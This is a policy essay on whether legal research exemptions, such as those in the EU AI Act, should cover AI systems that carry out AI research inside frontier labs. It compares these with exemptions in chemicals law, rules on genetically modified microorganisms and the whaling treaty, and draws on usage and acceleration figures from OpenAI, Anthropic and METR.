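# Research exemptions in AI regulation when AI systems do the research

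## Research exemptions and AI systems that do AI research

A research exemption frees research on something from the duties that apply to selling or using it. Such exemptions are common. For example, a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new pesticide, but a chemist who makes a little of it to study usually faces far fewer requirements. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the same idea. But the companies that build AI have begun to hand much of their own research to AI systems, and it is no longer obvious that the exemption fits this work.

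Legislators write these exemptions in three common ways. One is to exclude research from the law. The European Union's AI Act does this for an AI system or model if its developer made it and put it into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. In EU law, putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use. Another way is to start the duties only at sale or use, so that earlier work is exempt by default. The AI Act also does this, exempting research, testing and development on a system or model until a company puts it into service or places it on the market. Placing it on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of business. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines both clauses and treats it as an open question how much of a company's in-house use of AI falls under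 the Act.

The remaining way is a lighter licence, where the researcher needs some permission or has to file some papers, but faces fewer requirements than a seller. Drug trials work like this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a pharmaceutical company must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before and during testing. The company does this long before it may sell the drug.

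### Models, instances and deployment

A model is a trained network, made up of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and an architecture that determines how those numbers combine. An AI system is a model plus the components it runs with, such as its prompts and the databases it can search. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI system" because these components strongly affect what the model can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

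An AI instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own task. Because the model's weights are a file that can be copied, a company can run as many instances as it has chips for, around the clock. Companies call a model an "agent" when they have set it up to take a sequence of actions, such as running code, reading the result and trying again, rather than only answer as a chatbot would. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one AI instance.

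Internal deployment makes a model or system available only within the company that developed it, while external deployment makes it available to customers or the public. Kwon and Casper separate both from development, the stage at which a tool exists but nobody works with it yet. An internally deployed system is already doing jobs and producing value for the company. It often differs from the product that customers use. Companies use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and they can give an internal system permissions that no customer's chatbot would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch a training run.

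The line between development and internal deployment is blurry in practice, because a model can be in use while it is still being developed. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to company documents that Pistillo collects. Anthropic gave staff snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while the model was still in late-stage training.

### How a company builds a model, and who does which part

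An improvement to a frontier model begins as an idea, for example that the model would reason better if it practised on a different kind of problem. Testing the idea requires code and training data. Today that data includes large sets of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and has its weights adjusted towards whatever scored well. The training run occupies thousands of chips and can fail in many ways. Grading is needed during the run, to produce the scores, and afterwards, to determine whether the new model is better. The company then analyses the results to work out what happened, whether the idea was good and whether to use it in the next big run. Enough of these rounds produce a successor model, a later model that an existing model may have helped to design or train.

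In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work of building or improving AI systems. It has advanced furthest in writing code. By June 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune (2026) took both figures from a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

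OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) is the best public source for the other steps. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by phase of research, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing, but technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose notably. Fewer researchers came to the office hours that teams held to help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

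The public record on training data and grading is thinner. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues cite, already listed generating and curating training data among developers' uses of AI in early 2025. Grading by AI is routine enough that OpenAI relied on it for its own report. It had another agent classify outcomes to find out how often its agents succeeded at researchers' tasks.

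People still set research priorities at OpenAI, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. It is hard to tell how far this is because AI systems can't do this work and how far it is because companies choose to leave it to people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison, again by Favaro and Clark, of how well human researchers and Claude make AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, did better 64% of the time. If that result holds up, people still choose the experiments partly because companies want them to.

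### How far the automation has gone

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In its September report OpenAI declared the intern goal met. It defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI set the target, defined it and measured the result itself, so the announcement alone is weak evidence. Its usage figures are more informative. Until June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by usage was spending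 more than $600 a day on agents, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000.

An agent-workday is a unit of running time, and nobody has shown that it equals a day of a researcher's work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* treats the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, where people decide what needs doing and agents take on bounded pieces of it. That interpretation seems right, but for the law of research exemptions, the amount of work may matter even where agents replace no one.

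Usage is weak evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI development. The closest outside look at that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

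METR saw a good deal of Anthropic's internal information but did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data, employee surveys and roughly 15 interviews.

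Bot Mutiny's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. This is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year produced about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

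METR tentatively attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it thinks that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. That fits what Anthropic said in the spring about the unusually large jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview, as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify were due to human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved to make sure. If METR is right, the change in who drives the progress happened within about a year.

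Outside readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. The benchmark analysis remains public, but it has wide error bars. The full evidence, which persuaded the people who saw it, may be stronger or may just be harder to interpret. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

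Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reproduces the wording from the April 2026 version. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall capabilities that it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further automation could accelerate progress even more. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a doubling here means two years of baseline progress in one year. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

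As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned in the 2 November version of its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner compares the two versions and points out that Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the doubling in current models, and it did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The day before the amendment, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

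Both statements can be true, and METR's numbers help show why the observed case is close. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Then the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or roughly 1.7, which is large but still short of two. The people best placed to judge disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that mid-July models had already crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner notes that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point. Ajeya Cotra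 of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the later evidence shows that it now has been.

A company writing a prospectus has reasons to declare early that it has reached the threshold. Companies get into trouble for leaving out risks, and some investors will have liked hearing about this one; Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took AI that builds better AI to be the core of the business plan. But the declaration also added work, because the policy attaches plans to the threshold, including recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to watch for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems.

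### Where people still hold up the work

None of these companies claims to have removed people from the research process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. In the present stage, agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In an undated future stage, "closing the loop", they would build and train their successors. A model would also meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in November that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that.

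The most direct evidence that people are still needed comes from OpenAI's logs, which cover tasks that agents completed successfully over the preceding six months. Of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents need significant human steering, and more of it as tasks get harder. However, somewhat under half of those completed tasks involved no human intervention.

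More code does not necessarily mean more research progress. In a July note on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) explains why counting lines misleads. AI code may be more than twice as wordy as human code for the same function. A lot of it may be low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Some may be written because producing code this way is fun, and may contribute nothing to the research. Self-reports can also be unreliable. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers likely too high. Anthropic estimated that the overall effect on its research was "well short of" a doubling.

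Even a real gain in labour productivity speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power, and faster researchers do not bring more chips. According to a guess in the July note, overall research speed would double only when researchers had become about 3.5 times as productive. In the simplest formula that economists use for two inputs, progress is proportional to L^a × C^(1−a), where L is labour and C is computing power. If C stays fixed and a 3.5-fold rise in L doubles progress, then a is ln 2 ÷ ln 3.5, or about 0.55. On this guess, labour has slightly more than half the weight and computing power has the rest, however many AI instances are at work. OpenAI similarly expects that as agents take over the tasks that are easy to automate, those that are hard to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

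Bottlenecks should not carry too much weight in decisions about a research exemption. Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Bottlenecks also concern speed, and a research exemption need not depend on speed. People may be the slowest part of a process and still see very little of what happens in it.

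### The argument for narrowing the exemption

The case against treating this work as ordinary research can be put in four steps.

1. The law exempts research because research is small, contained (its effects stay within the place where people run it), supervised by qualified people, and not yet something that anyone relies on.
2. Automated AI research lacks some or all of these features.
3. An exemption should reach no further than the reasons for it.
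4. So automated AI research should lose the exemption, at least in part.

Much of the second step draws on Kwon and Casper. They argue that AI regulation inherited its assumptions from product regulation: that development comes before deployment, that the danger lies in outside use, and that duties should therefore begin when the product enters the market. A system that writes code, launches training runs and calls on other AI systems inside the company fits none of these assumptions. Their conclusion is milder than step 4. They want lawmakers to decide deliberately about internal deployment, and they set out options and their drawbacks.

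Each step can fail separately. The first is a claim about why legislators exempted research. They may instead have wanted to protect free inquiry, or thought that a regulator cannot sensibly judge something that does not exist yet. If those were the real reasons, even an enormous laboratory could deserve its exemption. The second step consists of four factual claims, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others. The claim about scale is the easiest to document. The OpenAI logs contain evidence both for and against the claim about supervision.

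The third step is close to an old legal maxim, that when the reason for a law ceases, so does the law. The usual reply is that rules are often deliberately broader than their reasons. A clear rule is easier to apply than a fresh inquiry into each laboratory, and a researcher who cannot tell in advance whether an experiment is exempt may not run it.

There is also a gap between "some or all" in step 2 and the conclusion. If the exemption requires all four features, a project that lacks any one of them loses it. If the features are weighed together, a very large project under excellent containment might keep its exemption, and a small, sloppy one might not. The words "at least in part" allow either reading, so a legislator would have to choose one.

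A hypothetical lab has no customers and has trained a frontier model that it has not released. For 90 days, it runs 20,000 instances of that model continuously to design and train the successor. The instances propose changes, write the code, produce and grade the training data, monitor the runs and write up the results. At the end, the lab has a new set of model weights.

Running 20,000 instances 24 hours a day for 90 days adds up to 43.2 million agent-hours. A person working 1,800 hours a year would need 24,000 years to work that many hours, although an agent-hour may be worth much less than a human hour, or for some tasks more. Each day, the instances run for the equivalent of 60,000 eight-hour shifts. In August, OpenAI reported a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday. To match that ratio, the lab would need more than 19,000 researchers working every day, including weekends.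 If it has a few hundred, it has far more agent work per researcher than OpenAI did.

If a law's duties begin at sale, the lab has no duties for this model yet, because no one outside the lab has bought it, used it or heard of it. But 20,000 instances have been working inside the lab for three months, and the lab has used their output to build the model's successor.

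## The conditions other fields attach to exempt research

The argument for narrowing the exemption starts with a claim about why the law exempts research. Older exemptions can be used to check this claim because most of them list what a researcher must do to qualify, though the lists are only indirect evidence of what legislators were thinking. If legislators exempted research because it was small, the exemption should stop applying once the research gets big, which is the case in some fields but not others.

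### One tonne a year under REACH

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), aims to ensure a high level of protection for human health and the environment. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Some dangerous substances are also subject to authorisation, which requires a company to get permission to use them, and restriction, which bans or limits particular uses across the EU.

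REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or chemical research "under controlled conditions" in volumes below one tonne a year. ECHA applies the limit to each legal entity, so two companies studying the same substance each have their own one-tonne limit.

The definition gives researchers no extra relief from registration, because nobody has to register a substance in quantities below one tonne a year, for research or anything else. It does exempt them from the other two controls, authorisation and restriction. The trade magazine Cosmetics & Toiletries' *EU Regulatory Update* traces this exemption to Articles 56(3) and 67(1). A laboratory can therefore work with a few kilograms of a substance that the EU has banned from ordinary use, but only if it controls the conditions.

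Under ECHA's guidance, which Pistillo quotes, controlled conditions mean that the laboratory must have procedures to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment, for example by giving only qualified people access to the substance and by collecting the waste. Pistillo suggests that scientific research may face lighter rules partly because an accident in a controlled experiment would plausibly do less harm. That supports the claim about containment, though it is his inference and not a reason the legislators gave.

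Other parts of the guidance fit the argument less well. ECHA counts routine quality control and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples outside the body) as scientific research if they take place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions. A hospital laboratory that runs the same blood test every day relies on the results. So under REACH, research can be exempt even though people already depend on its results.

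REACH has separate rules for product-oriented research, which is scientific development related to a product or process, in any tonnage, including work in a pilot plant or full-scale production. According to ECHA, such work also counts as scientific research below one tonne, so its purpose matters only above that level. Britain kept the scheme after leaving the EU, and the Health and Safety Executive's *Research and Development (PPORD)* mentions drug development and the scaling-up of a production process as work that may need larger amounts. A company that needs a tonne or more can submit a notification and get a five-year exemption from registration.

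This exemption has more conditions than the one for small-scale science. Article 9 of REACH limits the quantity to what the research needs. It also allows ECHA to require that only the staff of listed customers handle the substance, in reasonably controlled conditions, that the public never receive it, and that any remainder be collected at the end. The revision history of ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D) and Product and Process Orientated* (2017) notes that the first five-year periods had begun to expire and that companies needed to know what to do next. Under REACH, a regulator therefore knows about large-scale product research and must review it periodically.

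On a literal reading, a large experiment with no product in view fits neither definition. A physicist who needed two tonnes of some new liquid for a detector would be over the limit for scientific research and would not be developing a product. The drafters probably thought this would rarely happen. Recital 28, which Pistillo also quotes, observes that scientific research "normally takes place in quantities below 1 tonne per year". They took a fact about what laboratories usually do and made it a limit. This is the best support in any of these laws for the idea that legislators exempted research on the assumption that it was small. (Pistillo uses the two definitions as a possible guide to the EU's AI Act, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research.)

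### As much as the research needs

The United States sets no fixed limit on quantity. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone who intends to make or import a new chemical for commercial purposes must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before doing so. The Act exempts chemicals that a company makes "only in small quantities solely for the purposes of scientific experimentation or analysis". The exemption applies whether researchers are studying the chemical itself or using it to study another substance, and it includes research to develop a product, so it is broader than REACH's category of scientific research.

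EPA's *Premanufacture Notification* (2014) defines small quantities as amounts "not greater than reasonably necessary" for research and development. In a related rule for its inventory of existing chemicals, EPA had presumed that anything a company made in amounts under 1,000 pounds (454 kg) a year was for research. It decided against a numerical limit for the exemption, explaining in the Federal Register (1986) that no single limit would allow for the variety of research in the chemical industry. Everyone who commented on the point agreed.

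EPA judges whether exempt research is small by comparing the quantity with the purpose, so a very large quantity is acceptable if the purpose requires it. Testing a new fuel in engines may take far more of the substance than testing a new dye, and both can be within the exemption.

EPA's definition of small quantities therefore gives little protection on its own, but the exemption has other conditions. EPA's *Exemption for research and development* (2024) requires that a "technically qualified individual" use the chemical or directly supervise its use. This person must be able to understand the health and environmental risks, and must be responsible for enforcing methods that minimise them and for the safety assessments and clearances needed to buy, store, use and dispose of the chemical. More than one person can share the role. EPA adds in its explanation that this individual must monitor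 the tests carefully and assess their results. Of the exemptions compared here, only this one expressly requires a qualified supervisor.

The manufacturer must also review what it knows about the chemical's risks to health and warn the people who work with it. It can skip the review if the work takes place entirely in laboratories that follow prudent practices. The American rule defines a laboratory as a contained facility that uses relatively small quantities, in containers that one person can easily handle. EPA refused to treat pilot plants as laboratories because they involve larger quantities and their workers may operate under weaker controls. Research in a pilot plant can still be exempt, because containment determines only whether the manufacturer must review the risks.

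A researcher may pass the chemical on, and EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* confirms that they may charge for it. But the buyer must use it only for research and must receive written notice of that limit and of any known health risk. Consumers may not receive it. A company generally has to go through the ordinary notification before it puts any amount to another commercial use.

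This last rule has exceptions. A company may sell a finished article that contains a research chemical. In EPA's example, the company could sell a car painted with a coating that contains an experimental pigment, but not a can of the paint. A company may also sell an existing chemical that contains traces of an experimental catalyst, if it made the product in the course of genuine research.

EPA's treatment of pesticide intermediates is even closer to the situation of AI companies. An intermediate is a chemical that a manufacturer uses up in making another one. A new intermediate qualifies for the exemption if the company is researching the intermediate or if the pesticide made from it is only for research. Otherwise, the company must notify EPA about the intermediate. By analogy, the exemption for a model used to build another model would depend partly on what the company intends to do with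 the second model.

A company decides for itself that it qualifies for this exemption, without applying, but must be able to prove it if EPA asks. It must keep records for five years, and if it makes more than 100 kg of the chemical in a year, the records must include the chemical's identity, its volume and what happened to it. EPA may never hear about the research. REACH is stricter about notification once a product-oriented project reaches a tonne.

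Exempt research does not always come with conditions under the American rules. The notification rules do not cover research by universities, governments and independent non-profit institutes, unless it is for eventual commercial purposes. They therefore do not require a qualified supervisor for this research or limit the quantity. Funding helps to determine whether a project is commercial. In EPA's example, research for a company that will hold the patent rights or trade secrets is commercial, even if a university does it, but research funded by an outright gift from a company, with no conditions on the money or the results, is not.

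### Why the EU stopped counting litres

A limit on quantity makes most sense if more of a substance means more danger. This is roughly true of many chemicals but less true of living things, because they reproduce. When genetic engineering reached industry in the 1980s, EPA saw that it might need a different definition of small quantities for experiments that release microorganisms into the environment. It left the question open in 1986 and has since moved microorganisms to a separate part of its regulations.

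The EU initially set a condition on the scale of the work. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/219/EEC* (1990) covered the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms, meaning work behind physical barriers, which chemical or biological barriers could supplement. It placed organisms in Group I if they met a list of safety criteria and in Group II if they did not. Operations were Type A if they were for teaching, research, development or other non-industrial or non-commercial purposes and were small in scale, "e.g. 10 litres culture volume or less". All other operations were Type B.

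The requirements depended on the combination of work type and organism group. For Type A work with Group I organisms, a user only had to keep records and show them on request. For Type B work with Group I organisms, or Type A work with Group II organisms, the user had to notify the authorities and could normally start after 60 days if they did not object. Type B work with Group II organisms needed consent before it could start. All users, including those doing small-scale research, also had to assess the risks beforehand and notify the authorities before first using an installation for this work. For Group II organisms, that first use needed consent.

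Eight years later, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 98/81/EC* (1998) replaced this system with four classes of risk, from class 1 (no or negligible risk) to class 4 (high risk), each with its own level of containment. After an initial notification of the premises, class 1 work needs no further notification. Class 2 work needs its own notification, and work in classes 3 and 4 needs consent, whether it happens in a factory or a university lab. If there is doubt about the class, the stricter measures apply until there is enough evidence to justify milder ones.

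The European Commission's *Report from the Commission based on the reports of Member States* (2001) explains that the 1990 directive was based on the scientific knowledge of the early 1980s and on limited experience with industrial uses. Ten years of extensive use had shown that the procedures did not match the risks, so the 1998 amendment abolished the sorting of activities "according to purpose and scale".

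Figures in the same report, from the old system's last years, illustrate the mismatch. Finland had 39 notifications for large-scale operations, 38 of them involving Group I organisms. Another 40 notifications involved Group II organisms, 39 of them for small-scale work. The United Kingdom received notifications of 228 new Type A activities with Group II organisms and none of Type B. Austria had only two activities at its third safety level, both of Type A. The large operations mostly used safe organisms, as one would expect if companies prefer to scale up production with something harmless, and the less safe organisms were mostly in small research laboratories. Volume was therefore a poor guide to danger, and an exemption for small-scale research would have covered much of the riskier work.

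Much of the EU's 1998 reform was deregulation. Parltrack's *Contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms GMM (amend. Directive 90/219/EEC)* summarises the parliamentary debate of March 1997, in which the Commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, said the aim was to simplify procedures without increasing the risks. Someone growing a harmless organism in a large tank benefited most. The preamble to the 1990 directive had also stated that escaped microorganisms may reproduce and spread across borders, which is a reason to doubt volume as a test. But the reports and debates put more weight on what people had learned about particular organisms.

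Scale is still one of the characteristics users consider when choosing containment measures, and notifications for class 2 and above include culture volumes. But under the 1998 rules, research gets no lighter treatment than production merely because it is research. The 2009 version of the directive, on EUR-Lex, also classifies contained uses by risk.

The lesson for AI depends on whether models are more like chemicals or microorganisms. As with microorganisms, the number of model instances on one day is a poor guide to how many there could be the next, although a company cannot get a hundred thousand more chips overnight. The EU could draw on years of laboratory experience when it sorted organisms into classes, but regulators have much less experience with frontier models, which change every few months.

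### Whales, and the fit between scale and aim

The best-known dispute over a research exemption is about whaling. The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling allows its members to set catch limits together. In 1982 they set the limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. But Article VIII allows any member government to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on number and other conditions that government thinks fit. Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the treaty.

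Japan began JARPA, a research programme in the Antarctic, in 1987 and replaced it with a larger one, JARPA II, in 2005. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling presented as research. The court gave its judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* on 31 March 2014.

The treaty leaves much to the government that issues the permit, so the judges first had to decide how much they could review. They held that a government's own view of its programme was not decisive. The court would ask whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether the killing was for purposes of that research. To answer the second question, it would examine whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives".

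The court declined to adopt Australia's definition of scientific research, which included requirements such as peer review, or to write its own. It did not examine Japanese officials' motives, because a government can have several motives for a programme that is still sound research. Selling the meat did not disqualify the programme, since the treaty provides for the whales to be processed and lets the government direct how the proceeds are used. But the court added that a country may not fund its research by killing more whales than the research reasonably requires.

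The court then examined the details of Japan's programme: the use of lethal methods, how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, how the planned catches compared with the actual ones, the time frame, the scientific output and the cooperation with other research projects.

JARPA II was supposed to study the Antarctic ecosystem, competition between whale species, the structure of whale stocks and ways to manage the minke whale. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, give or take 10%, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The previous programme had similar aims and took about 400 minke whales a year in its later seasons. Japan gave little explanation of why it needed twice as many, and it offered no study of whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. The samples of fin and humpback whales were smaller than Japan's own research plan required to detect one of the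 changes it was looking for.

Japan caught far fewer whales than planned. It took 853 minke whales in the first season, but the average over the programme was about 450 a year, and in 2012–13 it took 103. Over the first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan attributed the shortfall to a ship fire and to sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The court accepted that sabotage might explain some of the shortfall, but noted that the catch had already fallen to 505 and 551 minke whales in two seasons before the incidents Japan had documented.

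Japan maintained that it could still get useful results from the smaller catches. This damaged its case, because if 450 whales or fewer were enough, 850 had been more than the research needed. The programme was also meant to study competition between species, but it had almost no data from two of the three species it had planned to sample. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from JARPA II. Both used data from a handful of whales caught in the programme's feasibility study, and neither dealt with its objectives.

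The court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside the exemption. It agreed that JARPA II could broadly be described as scientific research. But the evidence did not show that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims, so the killing was not "for purposes of" that research. The court ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and issue no new ones for the programme. Judge Hisashi Owada dissented, partly because he thought the court had substituted its own assessment for one the treaty leaves to the government.

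The judgment matters for other research exemptions because the court found a limit in the words "for purposes of", even though the treaty sets no ceiling on the number of whales that may be killed for research. A programme can be real science and still be larger than its scientific purpose justifies. Many exemptions have similar wording, including the AI Act's "sole purpose" clause. Courts interpreting other laws are free to ignore the whaling case, though, and most national courts would probably give it little weight.

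An obvious weakness of the test is that a country can learn from a judgment against one programme what its next plan must justify. After the judgment against it, Japan stopped killing whales in the Antarctic for a season, then returned with a new programme and a planned catch of 333 minke whales a year. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, so no court ruled on whether 333 was reasonable.

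The test also depends on how precise the aims are. A biologist can calculate how many whales are needed to detect a given change in the age at which they mature. It would be much harder to say how many AI instances are reasonable for the hypothetical lab that has 20,000. If the lab's stated aim is to find out whether a particular training method works, 43.2 million agent-hours may look excessive, but if the aim is to build the best successor model it can, almost any number is reasonable. The same problem affects EPA's definition of small quantities. Both standards need someone to insist on an aim narrow enough to compare with the scale of the research.

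### The conditions side by side

The table includes both halves of REACH and of the American rules, and both versions of the EU's rules on microorganisms. An entry of "none" means the research provisions set no such condition, though another law may.

| Regime | Quantity | Containment | Qualified person | No supply to others | Fit between scale and aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, scientific research | Under 1 tonne a year per company | Controlled conditions | An example in guidance | None | None |
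| REACH, product-oriented research | None, but notification from 1 tonne | ECHA can require it | ECHA can limit handling to listed customers' staff | ECHA can bar supply to the public | Quantity limited to the research purpose |
| US chemicals, commercial research | No fixed limit | Not required, but removes the duty to review risks | Required | Researchers only, with written notice | No more than reasonably necessary |
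| US chemicals, non-commercial research | None | None | None | None | None |
| EU microorganisms, 1990 (Type A) | About 10 litres | Required | Staff training | Other EU law governs marketing | None |
| EU microorganisms, 1998 | One factor in choosing safeguards | Required, by risk class | Names and training of those responsible go to the authorities | Other EU law governs marketing | None |
| Whaling treaty | Set by each government in its permits | None | None | None; sale of meat allowed | Required, according to the court |

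No regime has all five conditions in a strict form, and no condition appears in every regime. The claim that the law exempts research because it is small, contained, supervised and not yet relied on therefore oversimplifies the history. A fixed quantity is the least common condition, and the EU dropped the one it had for microorganisms. Containment is central where something might escape, but it is absent from the whaling treaty, where the harm is the killing itself. Limits on supply come closest to the idea that nobody relies on research yet, but they concern outsiders, and none of these rules forbids a company to rely on the results of its own research.

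A weaker version of the claim holds. Where commercial research can harm outsiders, these laws usually attach some condition that limits the harm, and the condition varies with the danger. The regimes also differ on what happens when one condition is missing. The American exemption requires all of its conditions, so a company that uses tiny quantities but has no qualified supervisor loses it. The 1998 directive calls for an overall assessment, so better containment can make up for a more dangerous organism.

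One could also object that the conditions are concessions to safety and reveal little about why the exemption exists. If legislators mainly wanted to protect free inquiry, a project's size is irrelevant. Physics remained a science when its machines grew as large as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint, without mentioning its size.

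The American rule on non-commercial research is good evidence for the objection, since it frees universities from notification regardless of the quantity they use. The whaling judges also showed some respect for free inquiry when they refused to define science. But most of these conditions apply to how people carry out research and leave them free to choose what to study. The burden can also be light. Between March 1996 and October 1999, Dutch authorities approved 865 of the 875 notifications they received for work with modified organisms, and refused the other ten for lack of information. Those figures leave out experiments that researchers decided not to propose because of the paperwork, and no one knows how many there were.

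An exemption based on free inquiry also protects some laboratories more than others. Under the American approach, a company that wants to sell its successor model would not count as non-commercial, while a government institute could run the same 20,000 instances for the same 90 days without meeting any conditions, even though any danger from the work would be about the same.

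## Whether thousands of AI instances amount to deployment

The definition of internal deployment that Kwon and Casper use doesn't mention a number of instances, so a single working instance would be enough. The number may still make the hypothetical lab's work look more like deployment. Three engineers trying out a new model on a spare machine are plainly experimenting, but a lab running 20,000 copies around the clock for three months seems to be using the model for something. The number matters more for whether a research exemption should still apply, and the answer to that question depends on what one counts.

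### People, instances, work and consequences

A project can be large in the number of people exposed to it, the number of AI instances running, the amount of work those instances do, or the size of its consequences.

Product-safety law mostly deals with how many people are exposed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that testing before release is standard for products that mainly put the consumer at risk, as with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* uses the example of a faulty brake line, which hardly concerns the public until the car is on public roads. By this measure, the hypothetical lab's operation is tiny compared with a popular chatbot, because only the lab's own staff deal with the model. METR objects that a model can do harm inside the company before it has any outside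 users.

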